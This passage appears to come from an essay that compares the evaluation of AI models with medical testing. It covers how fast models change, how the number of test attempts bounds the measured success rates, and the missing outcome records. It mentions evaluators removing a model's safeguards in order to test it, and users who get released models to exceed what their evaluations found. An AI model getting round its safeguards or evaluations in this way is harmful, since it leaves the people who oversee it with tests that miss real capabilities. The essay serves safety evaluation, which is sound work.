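AI models also change too quickly for medicine's slower methods. The European prostate trial followed men for a median of 23 years, during which the PSA molecule did not change. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe FDA plans in which a maker of medical software agrees in advance on how its product may change. AI developers could similarly specify which changes to a model or its tools require a new evaluation.

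AI evaluators can copy a model, remove its safeguards and run the same test thousands of times, which no doctor can do with a patient. If no attempt succeeds, going from 50 attempts to 3,000 lowers the upper limit on the success rate from about 6% to 0.1%. For many tasks, the main obstacle to running more attempts is the cost of computing. Evaluators have little excuse for running only a few when the result will support releasing a model to millions of people.

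The lack of outcome records is the hardest problem. Researchers learned how poorly fetal monitors predict cerebral palsy by following up children whose traces they had kept. The worst harms that AI evaluations look for have not happened, so nobody can check the predictions against them. If a developer holds back or restricts the models that an evaluation flags, it will rarely learn which were false alarms. Smaller incidents can supply some of this evidence, as the break-in at Hugging Face did when OpenAI turned it into a new test. Developers could also record every case in which users got a released model to do something its evaluations had found it unable to do, and share those records with outside evaluators, who could begin to estimate how much the tests miss.
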